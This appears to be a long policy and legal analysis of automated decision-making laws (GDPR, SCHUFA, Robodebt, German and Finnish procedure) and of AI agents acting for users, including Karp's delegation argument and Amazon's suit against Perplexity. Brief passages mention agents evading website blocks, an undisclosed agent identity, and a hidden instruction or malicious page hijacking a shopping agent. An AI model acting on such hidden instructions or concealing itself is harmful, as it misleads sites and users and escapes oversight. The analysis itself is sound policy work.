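Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, applies to companies as well as authorities. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

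The Finnish data-protection authority applied Article 22 to an online service that assessed people's creditworthiness. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the authority gave the company 30 days to change the information it provided so that borrowers could understand the reasons for a decision and the logic behind it.

In December 2023, the European Court of Justice limited how far a company can get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe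 her an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have decided anything.

The court's test is what determined the outcome, rather than whether a person signed the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that this may weaken protection, because anyone can establish whether a person took part, but a rejected borrower may struggle to prove how strongly the bank relied on a credit score. The objection has some force, but the older test was easy to apply mainly because it was easy to satisfy. By the court's logic, an agent that recommends which employees to dismiss could itself be making the decision if the manager nearly always agrees.

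The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies and authorities may now automate most significant decisions even when none of the old exceptions applies. They must tell the person affected, let her respond, and have a human intervene if she asks. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement. The main change is that a human now usually gets involved only after the decision, and only if the person affected knows she can ask and does so.

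In September 2026, California adopted a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on workplace automation in October 2025, objecting partly that it would have required notices about innocuous tools. The new law avoids much of that objection because it covers only dismissals, but courts will have to decide how much a manager must do before the AI no longer decides alone, which is the question SCHUFA raised.

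### What each test can miss

These laws rely on a few tests, which can give different answers about the same decision.

| Test | Main examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority have discretion? | Germany's general Act | A simple rule that does serious harm |
| Does the case need individual consideration? | Finland; German tax and social law, more loosely | An unusual case that looks ordinary in the data |
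| How severe is the effect, and can anyone reverse it? | Canada; the GDPR, for severity | Small errors that add up across many people |
| Does a responsible human answer for it? | Australia's attribution clauses; the GDPR; Finland's right to correction | A person who is responsible only in name |

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, would have caused trouble for all of them. The government compared people's benefit records with their annual income from the tax office, and where it lacked details, it assumed they had earned that income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for the next six, when she earned nothing. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

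Dividing by 26 involves no discretion and, on its face, no consideration of the individual. Each debt might look moderate and reversible, because the government could refund it. The error was in the method, which an official had chosen once for everybody. A test applied to one decision at a time can easily miss that choice. A duty to consider what the person reports would have been more useful, provided the authority didn't leave her to prove her earnings from years before.

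### One benefit under two laws

Suppose a woman receives a monthly benefit of €600 that ends if she earns more than €1,500. In May, a register shows a payment of €1,900 from a former employer. The payment is back pay for work she did the previous year, and the benefit's rules allow the authority to disregard such payments where counting them would be unreasonable. A computer system is ready to stop her benefit from June. This example uses an invented benefit to illustrate real German and Finnish procedures.

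In Germany, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code would govern the decision. It allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't require a separate law to automate this benefit. The authority must consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated procedure would not have found, so the system should send her case to an official if she has written that the money is back pay. If she has written nothing, the back pay looks like an ordinary rise in income in the data, and the software may well stop the payment. German law normally gives people a hearing before an authority takes something away from them, but it makes an exception for adjusting income-related benefits, so she may first learn of the problem from the decision.

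Before automating the decision, the authority in Finland must check whether any part of the matter needs case-specific consideration. An official must assess whether it would be unreasonable to count a payment, because that question clearly needs such consideration. The software can then do the calculation and issue the decision. If the rules counted every payment in the month it arrived, without exception, the software could decide the whole matter.

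| Stage | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| She has not mentioned the back pay | Software may stop the benefit if the case looks ordinary | An official must judge any question of reasonableness that the case raises |
| She has explained it | The authority must consider it, probably through an official | An official assesses it, and software may issue the result |
| The notice arrives | Section 31a has no duty to disclose automation, though the GDPR has information duties | The decision must state that software made it |
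| She objects | She can use the ordinary objection procedure, but section 31a does not reserve the answer to a person | A person must decide her request, free of charge |

The two laws therefore differ most for someone who doesn't know that she should speak up. The German rule relies on a warning sign in the individual case, while the Finnish rule relies on the authority having recognised beforehand that back pay requires judgement, and on its systems being able to tell back pay from wages. If the register shows only "€1,900, employer", Finnish software could miss the issue as well. She would then have 30 days to request that a person correct the decision.

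It also matters when a decision takes effect. Under Finland's general rule, an authority may not carry out a decision while someone can still request a correction, but other laws can make exceptions, and benefit laws are an obvious place for one. If payments stop at once, a correction two months later gives her the €1,200 back but may come too late to pay her rent.

Under Canada's directive, unlike either law, the answer would depend on how much the loss would hurt her. If the assessment put the decision at Level III, a person would have to make it even if the rule required only arithmetic. If the same woman also had to repay past benefits, German law would be more likely to require an official's involvement. Once her circumstances have changed, the authority generally has to end the benefit for the future, but it has some discretion to spare people in unusual situations when it cancels past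 payments.

### The argument for a non-delegable core

All of these laws could change as software improves. Germany could permit more automated decisions, and a better system might recognise back pay more reliably than an official does. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some state decisions should stay with people however capable machines become. Its "non-delegable core" contains decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The areas it discusses include bail, immigration and child protection.

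The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument is open to challenge whenever machines seem to become wiser. Engin and colleagues base their case on accountability and leave open whether machines can judge well. An authority can log a system's outputs and inspect its reasoning, but it can't punish the system or remove it from office. In a democracy, a citizen can in principle trace power over her from an official to a minister, then to parliament and the voters. If software makes the decision, they argue, the chain ends in something that can't bear responsibility.

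For decisions in the core, they want a person to be present when the decision is made, rather than supervising from a distance or reviewing results afterwards. They don't think writing the system's rules is enough to keep people in charge, because rules written in advance can't settle these decisions, and whoever wrote them never considered the case. Having a second AI system check the first doesn't help either, because it adds another step without adding anyone who can answer for the result.

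They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as systems improve. The better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it, and in time she may stop trying. In Robodebt, the government gradually removed human review of debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

They are also concerned about patterns across many decisions. A welfare system may disadvantage one group slightly in each of a million cases, none of them serious enough for the core. An official looking at one file could not see the problem, so they ask for a body that continuously monitors the overall pattern and can correct it.

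### Are officials any better?

The proposal has drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. Officials are slow and inconsistent, and their delays make people wait longer for visas and disability payments. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Asylum is as strong a candidate for the core as any, yet those applicants' chances depended heavily on which judge heard their case.

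A well-designed program would treat the same facts the same way. An outsider could test it on thousands of invented cases, which no judge would agree to. Engin and colleagues accept that such systems can be more consistent and easier to inspect and contest than the bureaucracies they replace. They also hold that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would clearly improve results. But in their view, these advantages improve the decision without making anyone answerable for it.

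The strength of that reply depends on how far officials are actually held responsible for their decisions. A caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit rarely loses her job, and the claimant may never learn her name. The claimant's usual remedy is an appeal, and a tribunal can overturn an automated decision as easily as a human one. Robodebt is evidence for both sides. Removing the reviewers made errors harder to catch, but the scheme also ran for years even though ministers and senior officials were responsible for it throughout. Australia's attribution clauses suggest holding one senior person responsible for the whole system instead. When the system applies a fixed rule about income, it arguably makes more sense to hold that person responsible than a caseworker, because she can change the rule.

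Attribution works less well when the decision depends on the individual. A minister can defend an income limit that applies to everyone, but she can't explain why a particular child had to leave her parents if no one has considered that family. The parents are entitled to reasons from somebody who heard them and could have decided otherwise. This is the strongest part of the argument for reserving a core of decisions to people, and it applies even if an AI system would decide more accurately.

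However, it supports a smaller core than the four criteria suggest. A parking fine and a red light, for example, are both exercises of coercive power. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in each field to later work. If the reason for the core is that rules can't settle some cases in advance, then the need for judgement should mostly determine which decisions belong in it, and severity should determine how much effort the state spends checking whether a case needs judgement. A legislature can also shrink the core by replacing judgement with a rule. Section 35a wouldn't prevent the German government from making every benefit automatable by abolishing all the exceptions for hardship.

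Finnish Customs avoids part of the conflict by letting software approve but not refuse. Suppose an office has 1,000 applications and enough staff to spend ten minutes on each. If software can safely grant 700, officials have about 33 minutes for each of the remaining 300, and a person still considers every case before it is refused. The method suits benefits and permits that affect only the applicant, but not bail or gun licences, where a wrong approval can injure someone else. The 300 applicants also start at a disadvantage, because the official knows that the software did not approve them.

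## Does blocking delegation make things safer, and who may block it?

An agent can end up using a privilege that a company has reserved for its staff. Suppose an accounts manager is allowed to change a supplier's bank details but not to let an agent do it. She signs in and tells the agent in her browser to make the change, and the accounts system accepts it as hers. The company now has less control than if it had let the agent act openly, within limits.

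Alan Karp makes this objection in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a guest post for an industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation. An anti-pattern is a popular solution that tends to make the problem worse. Karp has worked on delegation in computer security for decades, and he thinks nearly everyone who issues permissions wants to control what happens to those permissions afterward.

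### How a ban can weaken security

Karp first argues that an issuer who limits delegation has to guess how the recipient's business will work. Suppose a supplier gives a customer access to its order database and lets the permission pass through at most three holders. If the customer later adds a program that countersigns each request, the program becomes a fourth holder and the customer's orders stop, even though the supplier had no reason to object to it. A list of approved recipients fails in the same way when the customer reorganises its departments.

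A ban on delegation also stops people from delegating only some of their permissions. Karp imagines someone who can query and update a database and wants to run a query with a program she doesn't fully trust. The safe choice is to let the program query the database and do nothing else. If the rules forbid delegation, she can't issue that narrower permission, so she might hand over her own credential instead. The program can then change the data in her name, and the log won't show which of them did it. Even a system that prevents people from sharing credentials can't stop her from relaying the program's requests through her own session.

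Karp relies on years of consulting and gives no figures, so his argument shows how people can evade a ban, but not how many do. The designers of SPKI certificates recorded much the same objection. Consumers can certainly evade a ban. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes people who give an agent control of a browser where they have already signed in, or give it the cookies that keep them signed in. Websites add tests to keep machines out, and developers soon find ways past them.

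The point about guessing at someone else's business is weaker inside a single company, because an employer knows its own accounts department. It can let a manager delegate to a deputy but not to an agent. The manager can still let an agent use her logged-in session, but the employer could make this harder by requiring a physical security key for each change of bank details. She could still use the key for the agent's change, but she would have to be there and do it deliberately every time.

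### Passing on a narrower permission

Karp would let the holder pass on part of her permission under a separate credential. In the database example, the program would get its own revocable token that allows only queries. He suggests that an issuer worried about further delegation attach a request such as "Please do not delegate" instead of blocking it. Someone who needs to delegate anyway gives a reason, and the system records the exception. He expects most people to comply unless the rule stops them from doing their jobs. When it does, the issuer can see from the log which rules need changing.

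Whether this is safer than a ban depends on how much narrowing reduces the danger. Let *F* be the yearly loss a company expects from one agent with its user's full credentials, *L* the loss from one agent with a narrowed permission, and *w* the share of employees who would evade a ban. For each employee who wants to use an agent, a ban leads to an expected loss of *wF* and delegation to a loss of *L*. The ban is therefore safer only if

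*w* < *L* / *F*.

The table applies this to 100 employees, 5% of whom would evade a ban. All the figures are invented.

| Privilege | Loss per narrowed agent (*L*) | Loss per agent with full credentials (*F*) | Total loss with a ban | Total loss with delegation | The ban is safer if fewer than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Query a database | £20 | £2,000 | £10,000 | £2,000 | 1% evade it |
| Grant administrator rights | £1,500 | £2,000 | £10,000 | £150,000 | 75% evade it |

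For database queries, Karp is right even if 95% of employees obey the ban. The calculation leaves out the value of the agents' work, which would strengthen the case for delegation. The result reverses for administrator rights, because narrowing them removes little of the danger.

### Administrator rights

People usually narrow a permission by making it expire sooner, limiting how many times it can be used and making it easy to cancel. These limits don't help much with the power to make someone an administrator, because a token that lasts one minute and works once is enough to do it. Cancelling the token afterwards leaves the new administrator in place, and by then they may have appointed others or altered the log.

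Karp's polite request doesn't help much either. It relies on people wanting to comply and on someone reviewing the exceptions later. An agent following a hidden instruction can easily fill in the box that asks for a reason, and if someone posing as an administrator has already copied data, that review can't undo the copying.

The company can still divide the privilege. It could let an agent restore access that an employee's job already includes, and it could let a manager delegate a single grant, such as making a named colleague an administrator of the accounts system until Friday. The agent then has almost no power, because the manager has made the decision and the agent only carries it out. The rest of the privilege is choosing who should have power over the system, and no narrower version of that choice would be useful to an agent.

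Karp's argument is therefore a good reason to divide privileges before reserving any, and to reserve few. Many people will find a way around a rule that blocks a task they do every morning, but they have little reason to evade one about something they do twice a year.

### Employer, account holder and website

When an employee asks an agent to book a hotel for a work trip, she, her employer and the hotel may each want to restrict the agent, for largely unrelated reasons. Her employer may want to cap the price because it pays the bill. She may be happy to let the agent use her loyalty account but not read her messages. The hotel may block all agents from its website.

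The employer has the clearest claim to block delegation. It gave the employee her permissions so that she could do its work, and it bears most of the loss if an agent misuses them. She may think the rule is foolish, but she can hardly claim that the company's administrator rights are hers to pass on. With a shopping account, it isn't obvious whose refusal should count, because the customer spends her own money but the shop owns the computers. Amazon and Perplexity have been arguing about this in court since November 2025.

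### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released the web browser Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers send websites a line of text that identifies them, and Perplexity chose not to use it to disclose that an agent was active. With that information, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

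Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising.

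On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had earlier indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it made no difference whether customers had agreed.

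Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to the legal publisher Mondaq. In that case, an appeals court held a company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook, with users' agreement, after Facebook told it to stop. Chesney's order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court paused the order on the day it would have taken effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

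On 4 August, a panel of three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. The panel found that the customer, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's computers, because the browser on her machine communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity receives pictures of the page and sends back instructions. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. The Act is also mainly a criminal law, so the judges resolved any doubt against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

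The panel found some support for Amazon's claim that the Assistant could introduce security risks, but not enough to favour an injunction. Only one of the risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully.

### Was the customer's consent enough?

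No ruling so far establishes that a customer's consent is enough, and Chesney held that it wasn't. The appeals judges decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, so they could leave aside whether Amazon also had to authorise the access. Smith added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The judges also left open whether new facts might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

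Amazon asked a larger group of appeals judges to reconsider because it feared that a ruling based on the wrong standard of review would "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

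Amazon then turned to contract law instead of hacking law, the option that the appeals judges had left open, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On the evening of 20 September, it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions Amazon's customers had accepted. Its amended complaint of 21 September, which also relies on contract law, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

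At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon try to prove its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

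### The economic case for a user's right

The courts have to apply laws that predate such agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask what the rule ought to be. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent use privileges she already has. She can revoke it at any time. The agent represents her and doesn't become an owner of the account, and it can't do anything she couldn't do herself. The right covers only how she uses her privileges. It wouldn't entitle anyone to collect a site's data in bulk, defeat its security tests or ignore its traffic limits.

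Their economic argument is that letting sites block agents at will discourages investment. A developer must spend money making an agent work well on a particular site, and a user spends time setting it up. Once they have done so, the site can threaten to block the agent unless it gets a share of the benefit, which economists call hold-up. The parties can't easily prevent this by contract, because nobody can foresee every change in the agent, the site or the threats to it. Developers and users who expect hold-up invest less, so some useful agents never get built.

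In a simplified version with invented figures, an agent would create £120 of value, and adapting it to the site would cost the developer £45. Zhang and Xu split the value using a standard formula, the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the parties could join. If the site has a veto, the user, developer and site must all take part to create the value, so each gets £40. The developer would lose £5, so it doesn't build the agent. If the user has a right to delegate, she and the developer can create the value without the site's consent. Each gets £60, so the developer builds the agent.

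Suppose the agent also causes £30 of harm to other people, and the developer could prevent it by spending £10. Under an unconditional right, the developer has no reason to spend the money because others bear the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation", under which a site may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse any agent that doesn't meet the standard. The standard would cover matters such as authorisation, audit records, traffic limits and data use.

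| Who controls delegation | Developer's profit | Harm to others | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The site | No agent | None | £0 |
| The user | £15 | £30 | £45 |
| The user, if the agent has a certificate | £5 | None | £65 |

The ranking depends on the figures. If safeguards cost £20 instead of £10, the developer wouldn't build the agent under certification either. In the simplified version, the site also gets nothing when users have the right, which would weaken its reasons to invest in fraud detection. Zhang and Xu accept that a site's veto can be the better rule where privacy, identity checks or network stability matter most. They present their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. The results of certification would also depend on who runs it. A lax certifier would allow the harm to return, and one influenced by large platforms could in effect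 restore their veto.

### The argument that only the means has changed

Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists that includes an employee of the AI company Imbue, base their argument on the user's autonomy. They hold that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent exercises her entitlement, not one of its own, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. They also compare the agent to a browser. A website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, and they see an agent as just another way to visit.

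Websites stop customers from sharing accounts with friends, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the customers' rights. Pattison and his co-authors reply that a friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while an agent gets no benefit of its own and would never have been a customer. That is true of the software but less clearly of the company behind it. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots of the pages its users visit, and such data may be valuable. Pattison and his co-authors would deal with this problem by treating an agent that collects training data for its developer as acting outside the user's authority. The comparison with a browser is also imperfect, because an ordinary browser doesn't choose which product to buy.

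Their proposal would also require agents to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. By that standard, Perplexity was wrong to leave out the identifying text, whatever the hacking laws require. Websites would have to disclose which agents they block and why. They could restrict an agent only in response to a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works.

The two duties depend on each other. At present, an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its developer has a reason to hide it. Websites then can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's program, so they have a reason to block everything. Karp describes the same result inside companies, where a flat refusal leads people to hide what they are doing.

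### The platforms' reply

Constantin reports that Amazon says services that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon compares these services to food-delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, copies account data and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them.

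Platforms in general add that agents increase traffic and make fraud harder to detect. Only some of these objections concern safety.

| Objection | Who bears the harm | Is it about safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stores passwords or leaks private data | The customer | Yes |
| The agent exposes other people's messages or details | People who never chose it | Yes |
| Automated orders hide signs of fraud | Customers, shops and banks | Yes |
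| The agent makes too many requests | The platform and its other users | Only if the service slows or fails; otherwise it is a cost |
| The agent picks a worse price or delivery | The customer who chose it | No, it is about quality |
| The agent skips recommendations and advertising | The platform | No |

Agents could add considerable load to websites. Platforms told Pattison and his co-authors that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. At that rate, total traffic would nearly double if one visitor in 20 switched to an agent. But a site can cap or charge for requests without banning agents. Also, most of the automated traffic that sites complain about still comes from programs collecting training data, which the proposed right wouldn't protect.

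The privacy objection doesn't depend on any platform's interests. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that two Californians filed a suit on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even when they had turned off the browsing history setting and had not opened the Assistant. Such addresses can contain search terms, passwords or account numbers, as Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* points out. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, Comet collected much more data than customers had agreed to share.

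Agents that ignore advertisements threaten Amazon's advertising revenue, which is approaching $20 billion a quarter, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon also has its own shopping agents to promote, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Both interests are reasons to ask for evidence of Amazon's security concerns, though neither proves that those concerns are insincere.

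Pattison and his co-authors think lost advertising may not be a legitimate reason to block an agent, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. They suggest that agents could instead make small payments for what they read. That may work for a news article, but they don't claim to have a complete plan. The payment system doesn't exist yet, so a site that loses its advertising income next year can't rely on it to replace that income.

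### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Karp and an employer who reserves privileges disagree almost entirely about facts. Both want fewer accidents and a log that shows who acted. If the employer found that hardly anyone evaded its ban, Karp's main objection would be much weaker. If it found agents being used in a third of its managers' sessions, it would have to admit that the ban wasn't working. The employer could look for signs of evasion, such as account activity that suddenly speeds up to machine speed.

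Several disputes between the platforms and the agent companies are factual too. An independent inspection could show whether Muse keeps customers' passwords in a form that Meta can read. Engineers can measure how much traffic an agent generates and test whether a malicious page can take control of it during a purchase. The court may still determine what Perplexity's servers were doing.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Suppose inspectors found that an agent leaked nothing, made no more requests than a person and never bought the wrong item. Amazon would still lose advertising revenue. It could still argue that a shop may choose how it does business, and the customer could still argue that she may decide how to use her own account. No experiment can determine which claim should prevail, so legislators will have to choose, or courts will when they interpret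 contracts that few customers have read.

How much risk an agent creates for other people is a factual question, but somebody has to decide what happens while the evidence is incomplete, and the two papers that favour users differ on this. Pattison and his co-authors would let the agent in unless the website produces evidence of a concrete risk. Zhang and Xu would let the website refuse until the agent has met a standard. Under the first rule, a customer could use a new agent with no record on the day it is released, whereas under the second she would have to wait until it is certified.
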